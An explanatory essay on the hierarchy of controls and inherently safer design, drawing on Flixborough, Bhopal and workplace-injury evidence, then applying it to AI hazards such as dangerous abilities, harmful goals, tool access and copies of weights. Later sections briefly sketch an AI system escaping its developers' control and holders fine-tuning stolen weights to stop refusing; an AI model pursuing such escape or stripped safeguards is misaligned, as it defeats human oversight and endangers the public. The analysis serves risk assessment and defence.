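# The Hierarchy of Controls and Inherently Safer Design Applied to Advanced AI

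## The ordering of safety controls and where it comes from

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways to protect people from a hazard, from removing the hazard altogether down to giving people protective clothing. Safety specialists use it to decide which measure to try first. Inherently safer design, a related principle from chemical engineering, holds that engineers should avoid or reduce a hazard through the basic design of a plant before they add equipment to guard against it. Both ideas come from workplaces full of solvents and machinery, but an assessor can also apply them to an artificial intelligence (AI) system by asking what property of the system could cause harm, whether its makers can remove that property, and, if they cannot, what protects people from it.

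A hazard is a property of a system or material that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine gas or the energy in a cylinder of compressed air. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Locking a bottle of acid in a cabinet lowers the risk but not the hazard, because the acid is just as corrosive. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called the residual risk.

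### The five levels

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes a version of the hierarchy with five levels. A rotary lawn mower can illustrate all of them. The chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot used the mower for a similar ranking in *Inherently Safer Design* (2004), and several of the measures below are his. The hazard is a sharp blade spinning at high speed.

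1. Elimination removes the hazard, so that nothing is left to control. The owner digs up the lawn and lays gravel, and no longer needs a blade.
2. Substitution replaces a hazardous thing with a less hazardous one that does the same job. The owner keeps the grass and cuts it with a string trimmer.
3. An engineering control puts a physical or technical barrier between the hazard and the people it could harm. The metal deck of the mower keeps hands and feet away from the blade, and a "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
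4. An administrative control is a rule, procedure, training or warning that works only if people follow it. The household agrees that nobody clears a jam with the engine running.
5. Personal protective equipment is what the exposed person wears, here steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

The controls are ordered by how much they depend on people, starting with those that depend least. According to NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two take continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. Gravel stays harmless without anyone having to remember anything. The deck protects as long as nobody takes it off, and the switch has to work at the moment the operator slips. The rule about jams works only if the operator knows it, remembers it and obeys it even when tired and in a hurry. Each step down the list adds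 something that has to go right every time. Hendershot says that a ranking of this kind holds "usually (but not always)", and how far accident records support it is an empirical question.

NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. A substitute can carry its own risks, so employers should compare them with the old ones before switching. Engineering controls can cost more at first than administrative rules or protective equipment, but tend to cost less to run. The best ones are part of the original equipment, block the hazard at its source, need little action from the user, do not interfere with the work, and prevent tampering. NIOSH tells employers not to rely on protective equipment alone when other effective controls are available. It is appropriate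 while better controls are being developed, or when other controls cannot reduce exposure enough.

### Flixborough, Kletz and Bhopal

Chemical engineers arrived at their own version of this thinking after an explosion at the Nypro works, a plant in Flixborough, England, that made a raw material for nylon. On Saturday 1 June 1974, a cloud of vapour ignited there and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been on the site on a weekday.

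*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975) reconstructs the accident from 70 days of evidence heard by a government court of inquiry. The plant passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors under pressure and at 155°C, well above its normal boiling point. In March one reactor cracked. The staff removed it and bridged the gap with a bent pipe 20 inches across, which they had drawn only in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces on it. Two months later it gave way, and the escaping liquid turned to vapour. Estimates of how much escaped vary, but a common one is about 40 tons.

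The court concluded that the modification, a botched repair, had compromised a sound plant, and it found nothing to suggest that the original design had created an unacceptable risk. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), asked why the plant had held so much cyclohexane. Only about 6% of the liquid reacted on each pass through the reactors. The plant had to separate the rest and send it round again, so it always held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid. A process that converted more of its feed on each pass would have needed less liquid, and any leak would have been smaller.

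Accounts differ on why the pipe broke, but this argument does not depend on the cause. The court rejected the theory that a smaller, 8-inch pipe nearby had failed first, whereas *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says that a fire on that pipe may have caused the rupture. Either way, the leak was large because the plant held so much cyclohexane. Kletz later complained that reducing the stock had not occurred to the official inquiry. That is a little unfair to the court, which remarked that companies might often get more safety for their money by spending it on the original plant instead of on elaborate safety systems. But the court did not ask how much cyclohexane the process needed.

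Kletz made the general case in a 1977 lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry at Widnes, titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which *Chemistry and Industry* printed in May 1978. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) recounts that he questioned the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material and the need for high temperatures and pressures, and that he urged companies to remove hazards where they could before relying on equipment and procedures to manage them. He first called the approach "intrinsically safer", but the name later became "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already had a meaning for electrical equipment.

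The lecture was more modest than its title. Kletz complained that designers "have given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" of hazardous material and simply accepted whatever quantity the design called for. Hendershot quotes the passage in CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers. Kletz thought designers could often reduce the inventory if they tried, but he did not want to ban plants with large stocks, and he expected that alternatives would often prove impossible.

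The Bhopal disaster showed that several safeguards can fail together. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it meets water. Refrigeration should have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved that equipment to another area. A scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic liquid, should have treated the rising vapour, but it was not running. A flare tower should have burned what was left, but it was out of service because of corroded pipes. The last safeguard, a curtain of water sprays, was corroding too and was too small for the release. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped into the poor districts around the plant. Close to 3,800 people reportedly died immediately, and the National Research Council cites estimates that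 up to 100,000 to 200,000 more suffered illness, disability or early death.

Every one of those devices had to be working that night, and none was fit for the job. Yet Kletz, in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), described storing MIC as "convenient but nonessential". MIC was an intermediate, which one step of the process made and a later step used up. A full tank let the later steps run even when the earlier one was not running, and the plant was not making any MIC at the time of the accident. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, Kletz wrote, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. A shanty town had grown up beside the works, and he extended the slogan to people, who cannot be hurt if they are not there.

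Within a year, by Kletz's account, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates. They could have done so earlier, since the lecture had been in print for six years, but Flavell-While reports in the profile *Trevor Kletz* that Kletz doubted the people concerned at Union Carbide had ever heard the phrase.

### Four strategies and four kinds of measure

Kletz and other engineers turned the slogan into a set of design strategies. His names for them, such as "intensification" and "attenuation", still appear in the literature. The usual list now is minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. It comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which American chemical engineers founded in 1985 after the Bhopal disaster.

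Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material or using smaller equipment. Hendershot describes a European company that made fine chemicals from phosgene, a toxic gas, and used to store many tons of it between processes. The company developed a unit that produces phosgene on demand and feeds it directly to the process that consumes it, with no storage in between. Substituting means switching to a less hazardous material or reaction. For many years, manufacturers made acrylate esters from acetylene and carbon monoxide, with the help of a toxic nickel compound. Most now start from propylene, which is flammable but avoids most of the other hazards.

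Moderating means using a hazardous material in a milder form or under milder conditions. In one application, engineers replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, which reduced how far a hazardous vapour cloud would spread after a leak by a factor of up to ten. Simplifying means removing complexity that gives people and equipment extra chances to fail. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd suggest building some plants vertically so that gravity feeds the vessels, which eliminates a pump that could leak.

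Simplifying works mainly by making errors and breakdowns less likely. Minimising, substituting and moderating can also change how bad the worst accident can be. Alarms, valves and training mostly make an accident less likely or catch it early, but if they all fail, the full quantity of material is still there. Keeping a smaller stock limits the damage even if every other safeguard fails. The National Research Council adds that the reduction should be permanent and inseparable from the process, so that nobody can switch it off or let it deteriorate.

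A design is inherently safer only in comparison with another, and only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or on sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which removed the dangers to the household but turned out to damage the environment. Chlorofluorocarbons were inherently safer with respect to fire, but not with respect to the atmosphere. Designers have since gone back to a flammable gas in some home refrigerators, but in quantities as small as 120 grams. In some products, such as gasoline, the hazardous property is also what makes them useful.

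Since most plants cannot eliminate every hazard through design, chemical engineers also sort safety measures by how they work. An inherent measure removes the hazard or makes it much smaller, such as by replacing a flammable solvent with water. A passive safeguard protects without any device having to act. For example, a dike around a storage tank holds a spill because of its shape. An active safeguard must detect something and respond, like a switch that senses when a tank is about to overflow and shuts the feed valve. People carry out procedural measures. For example, a plant might train its operators to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor when the temperature passes 75°C.

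In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz uses fire to illustrate the first three and explains how the active and passive measures can fail. Water sprays are active, so someone or something has to turn them on, and even then the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive and doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a non-flammable material removes the fire hazard itself.

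The boundaries between these categories are sometimes unclear. Suppose a runaway reaction could reach 120 pounds per square inch, and the designer puts it in a vessel built for 200. Some engineers call this design inherently safer because no conceivable runaway would burst the vessel, while others call it passive because the pressure still builds up and the vessel only contains it. Hendershot thinks the label doesn't matter in a chemical plant as long as the design is right.

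A plant normally needs all four kinds of control at once. In 2008 a vessel ruptured and caught fire at an insecticide factory in Institute, West Virginia, the sister plant of the one at Bhopal, killing two people. A tank of MIC was still kept nearby. Murphy and Ackroyd credit a shield against flying debris, and water cannons to keep the tank from overheating, with stopping the accident from spreading to it.

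### The three-step method

Designers of machines and consumer products work with a shorter list. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish Guide 51 for the committees that write safety standards. Its third edition, ISO/IEC (2014), expanded the part on the three steps of risk reduction: make the design itself safe, then add guards and other protective devices, then give users information about the remaining risk. The machinery standard ISO 12100 follows the same sequence. Keyence's *3-step Method*, a manufacturer's guide to that standard, lists the steps as inherently safe design measures, safeguarding and complementary protective measures, and information for use.

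According to an earlier edition of the machinery standard (ISO, 2003), measures built into a machine's own characteristics are likely to stay effective, whereas even well-designed guards may fail or users may defeat them, and people may not follow the instructions. This reasoning is close to NIOSH's, but NIOSH is addressing an employer who can supervise the work every day, while the three steps are for a designer who will never meet most of the users and can influence them only through the machine itself, its labels and its manual.

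The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| NIOSH level | Kind of measure in chemical engineering | Step in Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Inherent | 1. Safe design |
| Substitution | Inherent | 1. Safe design |
| Engineering controls | Passive or active | 2. Guards and protective devices |
| Administrative controls | Procedural | 3. Information for users |
| Personal protective equipment | Procedural | 3. Information for users |

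The match in the table is loose in two places. The NIOSH list has no separate level for minimising or moderating. A plant that cuts its stock of a toxic gas from ten tons to ten kilograms has neither eliminated the gas nor substituted another substance for it. Minimising and moderating fit best beside substitution, since they change the hazard itself. The third step also covers only part of NIOSH's last two levels, because a designer can tell users to wear goggles or train their staff, but only the users can do it.

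### Terms from AI

The AI systems discussed here are built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only in small part from hand-written rules. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

Training is the process of adjusting those numbers. It usually begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training, generally on much less material, that changes how the model behaves or what it does well. Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to give the model the goals and conduct its developers intend. A developer might use it to make a model explain how nerve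 agents affect the body but refuse to help anyone make them.

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world, for instance by running code, sending messages or spending money. A non-agentic system only answers or predicts. A developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent, without changing the model itself, by connecting it to software that carries out its answers and reports back the results. General AI means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for.

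## How well the ordering predicts which controls work

Safety professionals usually present the hierarchy of controls as a ranking of how well measures work. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) describes warnings, procedures and protective equipment as the least effective and least reliable. Researchers have checked this ranking against injury records for some levels of the hierarchy, but hardly at all for others.

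### A hundred studies of accidents at work

The broadest comparison is a Campbell systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) searched for studies up to July 2015 and kept 100, which evaluated 120 interventions ranging from lectures to redesigned machinery. Only 16 were randomised trials. Another 30 compared groups with and without a measure, before and after it was introduced, and 54 tracked injuries over time.

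Most of the results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference, and 0.5 means roughly half as many injuries with it as without it. The interval beside each ratio is the range of values that fit the data. If it includes 1, the result could be due to chance.

| Measure | Follow-up | Evidence | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Two controlled studies | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
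| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | One randomised trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Lectures and other teaching | Up to 1 year | Three controlled studies | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Skills training | Up to 1 year | One controlled study | 0.91 (0.39–2.12) |
| Skills training | 1 to 3 years | One controlled study | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Enforcement of safety law | Up to 1 year | One controlled study | 0.86 (0.77–0.95) |
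| Enforcement of safety law | 1 to 3 years | Pooled controlled studies | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Enforcement of safety law | Over 3 years | Pooled controlled studies | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |

The reviewers concluded that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, and that campaigns, teaching and coaching achieve little or nothing on their own. Enforcement has a small effect, although it can still prevent many injuries because it reaches so many workplaces. (The figures for enforcement come from the review's summary table. The text gives a larger long-term effect, 0.77.)

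The 0.28 at the top of the table is less reliable than it looks. Of the two studies behind it, one tested a better container for used needles, which cut the injuries it was meant to prevent by about four-fifths but needle and blade injuries as a whole by only about 15%. The other tested a safer knife for opening boxes, and its result could have been due to chance.

Comparisons within a single trade are more persuasive because more of the circumstances stay the same. In West Virginia, logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had far fewer injuries than companies that did not (0.27). A separate programme offered loggers there eight hours of training, site visits and financial incentives, but made no difference (1.00). The study of box knives also tested training. The new knife did better (0.51) than lessons in knife use (0.91), though neither result was statistically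 significant.

Other results don't fit the ordering. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways of changing its drivers' behaviour to reduce accidents. Driver training, group discussions and a shared bonus all worked, with ratios between 0.53 and 0.72, but a campaign of films and leaflets did not. Eye protection is on the lowest level of the hierarchy. Managers at a Norwegian metalworking site made it compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries there fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. This was only one workplace, with no comparison group, but few of the engineering controls in the review did as well.

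### Controls that nobody has to decide to use

Dyreborg and colleagues put most weight on the narrower finding that engineering controls work best when they do not depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". The clearest evidence comes from hospitals that bought safer needles to protect staff from infected blood. In two studies, managers trained the staff and then took the old needles away, and injuries fell by 80% in one and 51% in the other. In a third, a large Texas hospital introduced safer devices but left the old ones within reach, and injuries fell by 22%.

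Mobile patient lifts still leave staff to choose whether to use them. One community hospital introduced the lifts and a policy against lifting by hand, and recorded injuries dropped by 44%. A medical centre did the same and saw no change. Few staff used the lifts at either place. The reviewers suspected that the drop at the community hospital came from staff reporting fewer of their injuries, because each unit had started paying its own injury costs.

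When the reviewers pooled their studies, however, this advantage was not clear. They called a control "passive" if it worked without a worker's decision and "active" if it needed one, though chemical engineers use the words slightly differently. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the average ratio was 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. Dyreborg and colleagues still read these figures as favouring passive controls, but the two averages are nearly equal. The evidence for the advantage therefore comes from a few close comparisons, like the one between the needle studies. The advantage is plausible and has a simple explanation, but nobody has measured how large it is in general.

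Safety laws also seem to work better when they change the source of harm than when they only require training. After the United States required safer needles by law, needle injuries in healthcare fell by about a third. A rule that required training for surface miners, without any change to the equipment or the site, produced no reduction that researchers could attribute to it.

### What the review could not test

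The review provides little evidence about the top of the ordering because it puts elimination, substitution and engineering controls into one category. That category includes replacing chainsaws with machines, for example, which is arguably a substitution. The pooled results therefore don't show whether removing a hazard works better than putting a guard around it. The review recommends that later reviews separate the three types of control.

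The line between engineering controls and protective equipment is also blurred. The reviewers counted surgeons' double gloves and a new firefighters' uniform as engineering controls, though NIOSH would call both protective equipment. Both did well, so part of the success of engineering controls, which ranked first, came from measures that belong at the lowest level of the hierarchy. The reviewers found only two studies of administrative controls and judged the evidence insufficient. In *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain*, a review of ways to keep workers cool, changes to the surroundings ranked first, as the hierarchy predicts, but clothing ranked second. Many of the most effective measures also cost too much to use.

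Some of the gap between equipment and training may come from how researchers measured it. A study of safer needles counts needle injuries, but a study of a training course often counts injuries of every kind, including many the course didn't cover, which makes any benefit look smaller. Dyreborg and colleagues make this point and note that 44% of the studies they appraised measured all work injuries together.

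The evidence is also uneven. The reviewers rated 50 of the 120 interventions as low quality and could not check whether failed measures had gone unpublished. They found only limited evidence that engineering controls have even a small effect beyond three years. Only four studies looked at fatal accidents. The review is mostly about cuts, strains and needle pricks, which happen often enough to count, so it cannot show which controls prevent rare disasters.

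### Objections from hospitals

A smaller study, *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017), examined whether the ordering is useful outside factories. It followed clinical teams at four British hospitals. The teams had learned to look for hazards before anyone was harmed, and then planned 42 controls. By the NIOSH list, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls, one was a substitution and none was an elimination. In the substitution, a hospital replaced a mixture of devices for preventing blood clots with one standard pump. Card and colleagues' earlier review of hospital investigations had similar results, with 78% of measures administrative and 3.3% eliminations.

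The pattern in construction is similar to that in hospitals. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* (Ajslev, Møller and colleagues, 2022) draws on 107 days spent with 12 respected safety coordinators on Danish building projects. Of the 280 measures that the coordinators persuaded others to adopt, about 54% were administrative, 35% were engineering controls and two were eliminations. Builders and clients refused another 71 proposals with a similar mix, which suggests that the coordinators seldom asked for anything more ambitious. Changing how incidents are investigated may not help much. An English mental-health trust stopped looking for a single root cause after incidents and began to examine the whole system of care, but *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the resulting recommendations were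 still administrative.

These counts show which controls people choose but not how well those controls work. Safety staff may settle for whatever is cheap and quick, or many problems may have no engineering solution. Liberati and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and make three objections to the ordering.

Their first objection is that a label such as "training" hides differences in quality. It covers both a slide lecture and a realistic emergency drill for a whole team, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both. Dyreborg and colleagues' evidence supports this, since the Swedish drivers benefited from discussions with coworkers but not from films and leaflets. Equipment still does better on average, but the average for training is a poor guide to how well a particular course will work.

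They also object that the ordering ignores how well a measure fits the hazard. If patients are harmed because nurses do not know a procedure, teaching it may prevent more harm than any device. Dyreborg and colleagues agree in part, since they found that measures worked better when they addressed a known cause of a specific injury. That is a reason to identify the cause before consulting the ordering, but it does not show that the ordering is wrong once the cause is known.

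The third objection is that the ordering leaves out the organisation. It describes the content of a measure, but not whether senior managers and respected clinicians support it or whether it lasts through the first busy winter. The ordering ranks patient lifts above a training course, but the lifts did little because the staff never took them up. Removing the old needles avoided that problem, although a manager still had to decide to remove them.

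The review does not answer Liberati and colleagues' broader point about healthcare. The hospital successes it reports mostly concern staff injuries from needles and heavy lifting, where there is an object to replace or redesign. Two of the four teams were trying to get staff to recognise and treat sepsis or blood clots in time, where there is no such object. However, Liberati and colleagues measured no outcomes, so they cannot show that the 35 administrative controls worked. Sorting the controls was not straightforward either. Two researchers working separately put six of the 42 on different levels before discussing them.

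### Making firms look for safer designs

Governments have tried to use laws to push chemical companies towards the controls at the top of the ordering. New Jersey requires companies that handle very dangerous chemicals to review inherently safer options, and Contra Costa County in California has a similar rule for its refineries and chemical plants. The obvious test of these rules is whether accidents are less common where they apply.

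The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has examined this twice and reached different conclusions, according to its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In 2019 it found that accident rates were no lower in places with such rules than in the rest of the country, and decided that a national rule would probably not help. In 2022 it decided that this comparison was inconclusive. New Jersey's refineries and chemical plants had between zero and two accidents a year, too few to show an effect in either direction. Contra Costa has only a handful of plants, so its accident counts are also too low to show an effect.

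Counting accidents also misses much of what inherently safer design is meant to do, because a plant that stores less hazardous material may leak as often as before but do far less damage. A fair test would compare the worst accident each plant could have before and after the rule, or at least count how many plants changed their designs. The EPA compared accident rates, which don't measure either.

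Federal policy has reversed twice on this thin evidence. The EPA first required an analysis of safer technology in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019, and brought back a stronger version in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024). Under that rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most closely regulated processes must analyse safer alternatives. A smaller group must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and adopt at least one safeguard: plants within a mile of another such plant, plants that have had a recent accident, and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a gas that is lethal at 30 parts per million. The analysis covers roughly 11% of the plants in the EPA's accident-prevention programme, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Finalizes Critical Chemical Disaster Prevention Rules*.

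Even this rule does not require an inherently safer design. A company can instead use a passive safeguard, such as a blast wall, or a combination of alarms and procedures that reduces the risk as much. Even so, industry groups challenged the rule in court two months after its publication, in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for Review* (2024).

Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply, but most may never have to. In March 2025 EPA announced it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to drop the requirements for existing plants. New processes in every industry would still need an initial analysis, but no company would have to act on the result. The proposal was still pending in July 2026.

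EPA's main argument is about cost. Adopting the safeguards would cost companies about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected plants cost about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The safeguards would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% with the cost of the analyses included, and EPA knows of no data to suggest that they would. It also warns that a redesign can create new hazards, and argues that a plant's owners are best placed to judge. But its estimate of accident costs leaves out some kinds of damage, and a ten-year average is very little help in estimating the risk of a disaster that might happen once in fifty years, just as the Bhopal plant's accident costs for the decade before its disaster would have been.

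The California Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states objected that the EPA had not shown a sufficient basis for the change. The EPA points to a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, but SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) cites a report that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Neither trend shows what safer designs contribute, because most plants have never had to consider them.

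A duty to consider safer designs is itself an administrative control. It works only if managers take the analysis seriously, and a company that wants to keep its process can usually find reasons to do so. EPA similarly argues that an assessment brings no benefit unless the plant changes. The agency uses this as a reason to drop the assessment, but it could equally be a reason to require the change, as the needle law did.

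### What carries over to AI

None of the numbers above apply to AI. An odds ratio for needle injuries can't be used to estimate how often a language model will help someone make a weapon. The harms that worry people most about advanced AI are rare or have never happened, so nobody can run 100 studies of them.

The reasoning behind the numbers transfers to AI more readily than the numbers themselves. A control is more dependable when fewer people have to make the right choice, and fewer devices have to work, each time the hazard is present. Dyreborg and colleagues provide some support for the part about choices, while the part about devices rests more on accidents such as Bhopal. An assessor can apply both parts to an AI system by counting the choices and devices that have to go right. A rule against misuse depends on every user obeying it, and a filter depends on recognising each dangerous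 request. If a model never learned the dangerous material, neither has to happen, as long as nobody supplies that material later. The needle studies also suggest checking whether a developer that releases a safer model has withdrawn the old one, because people can keep using an old model that remains available, just as they can keep using old needles left in the cupboard.

Hospital staff had a strong reason to use patient lifts, which protected their own backs, yet few did. Some users of an AI system, by contrast, will try to defeat its controls, and the people they harm may be strangers. Controls that depend on the user's choice should therefore work less well with AI than they did in hospitals. Engineering controls may also lose some of their advantage, because an adversary, unlike a needle, will look for ways around a technical barrier.

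## Naming the hazard and placing a measure in the ordering

An assessor has to name the hazard a safety measure acts on before placing the measure in the ordering, because a measure for AI can rank high against one hazard and low against another. Chlorofluorocarbons, similarly, were an improvement for only some hazards.

Naming the hazard is usually quick in a chemical plant. Reference books list the hazards of chlorine, and a plant can reduce such hazards only by changing its materials, quantities or operating conditions (Hendershot, American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2012). Large language models have no such reference book, and writers on AI do not agree on what to call a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows Guide 51 and defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and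 colleagues, 2024) uses "risk source" for much the same idea but expresses no strong opinion about the word. Defining a hazard as a property is narrower, but it suits this purpose because a designer can sometimes remove a property.

### Five candidate hazards

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities (things a model can do), 10 propensities (things it tends to do), and 13 affordances and circumstances, such as the tools a model can use and the number of people using it. Five candidates cover most of what an assessor needs from that list.

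A dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software or explaining how to make a virus more contagious, is one that would let the model or its user do serious harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls such hazards "competence-based" because the harm comes from the system working well, so a tester who looks only for malfunctions will miss them. As with the flammability of gasoline, the dangerous property is often the useful one. For example, a company can repair the flaws that a model finds in its software.

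A harmful goal is a tendency to pursue something the developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard, and whether it must first threaten billions of dollars of damage. On the definitions used here, it is a hazard at any scale, and the amount of damage it could cause is part of the risk. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users has the same kind of flaw as a power grid control system that has learned to please its operators, but the grid system carries a much larger risk.

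The power to act is the ability to carry a plan through many steps without a person approving each one. Access to tools determines what those steps can affect, such as computer files, bank accounts or laboratory equipment. A system can have much of one and little of the other. An agent in a sealed test environment may act freely for hours and affect nothing outside it, while a model with a bank connection may need approval for every payment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on tools and other affordances because people can easily assess and restrict them. It recommends asking whether the task requires each one.

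The last candidate is copies of the weights. A copy comes without the developer's filters, and its holder can train it to stop refusing requests. The number of copies is a little like the stock of cyclohexane at Flixborough, but deleting one copy achieves almost nothing if another remains.

Serious harm usually needs several of these. A terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot relies on the model's dangerous ability, but the model doesn't need a harmful goal. A system that escapes its developers' control would probably need a harmful goal, the ability to outwit people, the power to act and some tools. Removing any necessary part blocks that route to harm but may leave others open.

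Naming a hazard is also easier than showing that it is absent. A chemist can measure how toxic a gas is, but a test for a dangerous ability in a model is conclusive only if the model shows the ability. If testers fail to draw it out, the model may still have it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. It adds that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities can be too sensitive to share.

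*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats a hazard as a state of the whole system, including the staff, their incentives and the organisation around them, rather than as a property of the model. Its example is a program that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. The developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients had spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The program worked as designed, and the harm came from a choice the developers had made before training.

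The example shows that an assessor should describe the setting along with the property. "Can find software flaws and is open to anonymous users" is more informative than "can find software flaws". But a definition this broad is hard to use for ranking measures, because no single measure can remove a hazard that consists of the whole organisation. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future AI, which are part of what worries other researchers. They do agree with Kletz that it is better to design a system without hazardous points than to control them, and they find that AI research neglects this approach.

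### One measure at several levels

Suppose a developer removes virology papers from its language model's pretraining data because it fears the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. This measure's level in the hierarchy of controls depends on which hazard the assessor has named.

If the hazard is the model's own ability to help, the measure acts on the hazard itself. It eliminates that ability if the model learns nothing useful, and minimises it if the model still learns some of the knowledge from other texts. Experiments are needed to determine how much it still learns.

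If the hazard is the published knowledge, the measure ranks lower, with engineering controls. The papers are still in libraries and on the web, and the developer has only put a barrier across one route to them.

If the developer then gives the model a web browser, the model can look up the papers that filtering removed from its training data. The relevant ability is now that of the model and the browser together. Filtering may still make the model slower or less reliable at virology, but it no longer comes close to eliminating the hazard.

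If the hazard is copies of the weights, the measure makes each copy less dangerous, because a thief gets a model that knows little virology. A skilled thief could still train it on the missing papers. If the hazard is a harmful goal, the measure has no place in the ordering, because the model would still have the goal and could pursue it in ways that need no virology.

A developer can therefore move a measure up the ordering just by describing the hazard more narrowly. To guard against this, an assessor should write down the hazard before looking at the measure, and should describe the system as people will use it, including its tools. In this case, the developer feared that someone would make a virus with the system's help. The hazard is the whole system's ability to help, so the measure counts as minimisation if the model has no browser and as something weaker if it has one.

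### Three tests for placing a measure

Once the hazard has a name, three tests settle most placements.

1. Does the protection survive if a device fails? In an AI system the device is usually a program that has to detect something and respond, such as a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. If the classifier crashes and the main model then answers everything, the safeguard was an active one.

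2. Can anyone undo the measure without rebuilding the system? An inherent measure in a chemical plant is part of the process itself, but for AI this is a matter of degree, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. The assessor has to ask how much data, computing power and skill it would take to bring the hazard back, and who has them. If an afternoon of fine-tuning is enough, undoing the measure is more like unbolting a guard than rebuilding a plant.

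3. Does someone have to choose to comply each time the hazard is present? Every measure needs a developer to adopt it once, as hospital managers did when they withdrew the old needles, but a rule needs someone to obey it every time.

A measure belongs at the top, as elimination, substitution or minimisation, if it changes the hazard itself and passes all three tests. If the hazard remains behind a barrier that works without anyone's compliance, the measure is an engineering control. It is passive if no device has to respond and active if one does. A measure that depends on compliance is an administrative control.

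A developer can keep an agent off the internet by running it on a computer with no network hardware, putting it behind a firewall, or instructing it not to go online. Running it without network hardware eliminates the agent's network access. This measure doesn't depend on a device working or on anyone obeying, and undoing it requires altering the machine. A firewall is an active engineering control because it has to inspect and block traffic, and an administrator can change its settings in a minute.

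The written instruction works only if the agent follows it, so by the third test it is an administrative control, even though it is given to a program rather than a person. Alignment training makes a model more likely to follow its instructions, but whether it is also an administrative control is a separate dispute.

### Published attempts to apply the ordering to AI

Researchers have applied engineers' safety strategies to machine learning for at least a decade. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) considered programs that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The hazard was a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the world. Varshney compared inherently safe design to leaving hydrogen out of an airship instead of trying to stop it from igniting.

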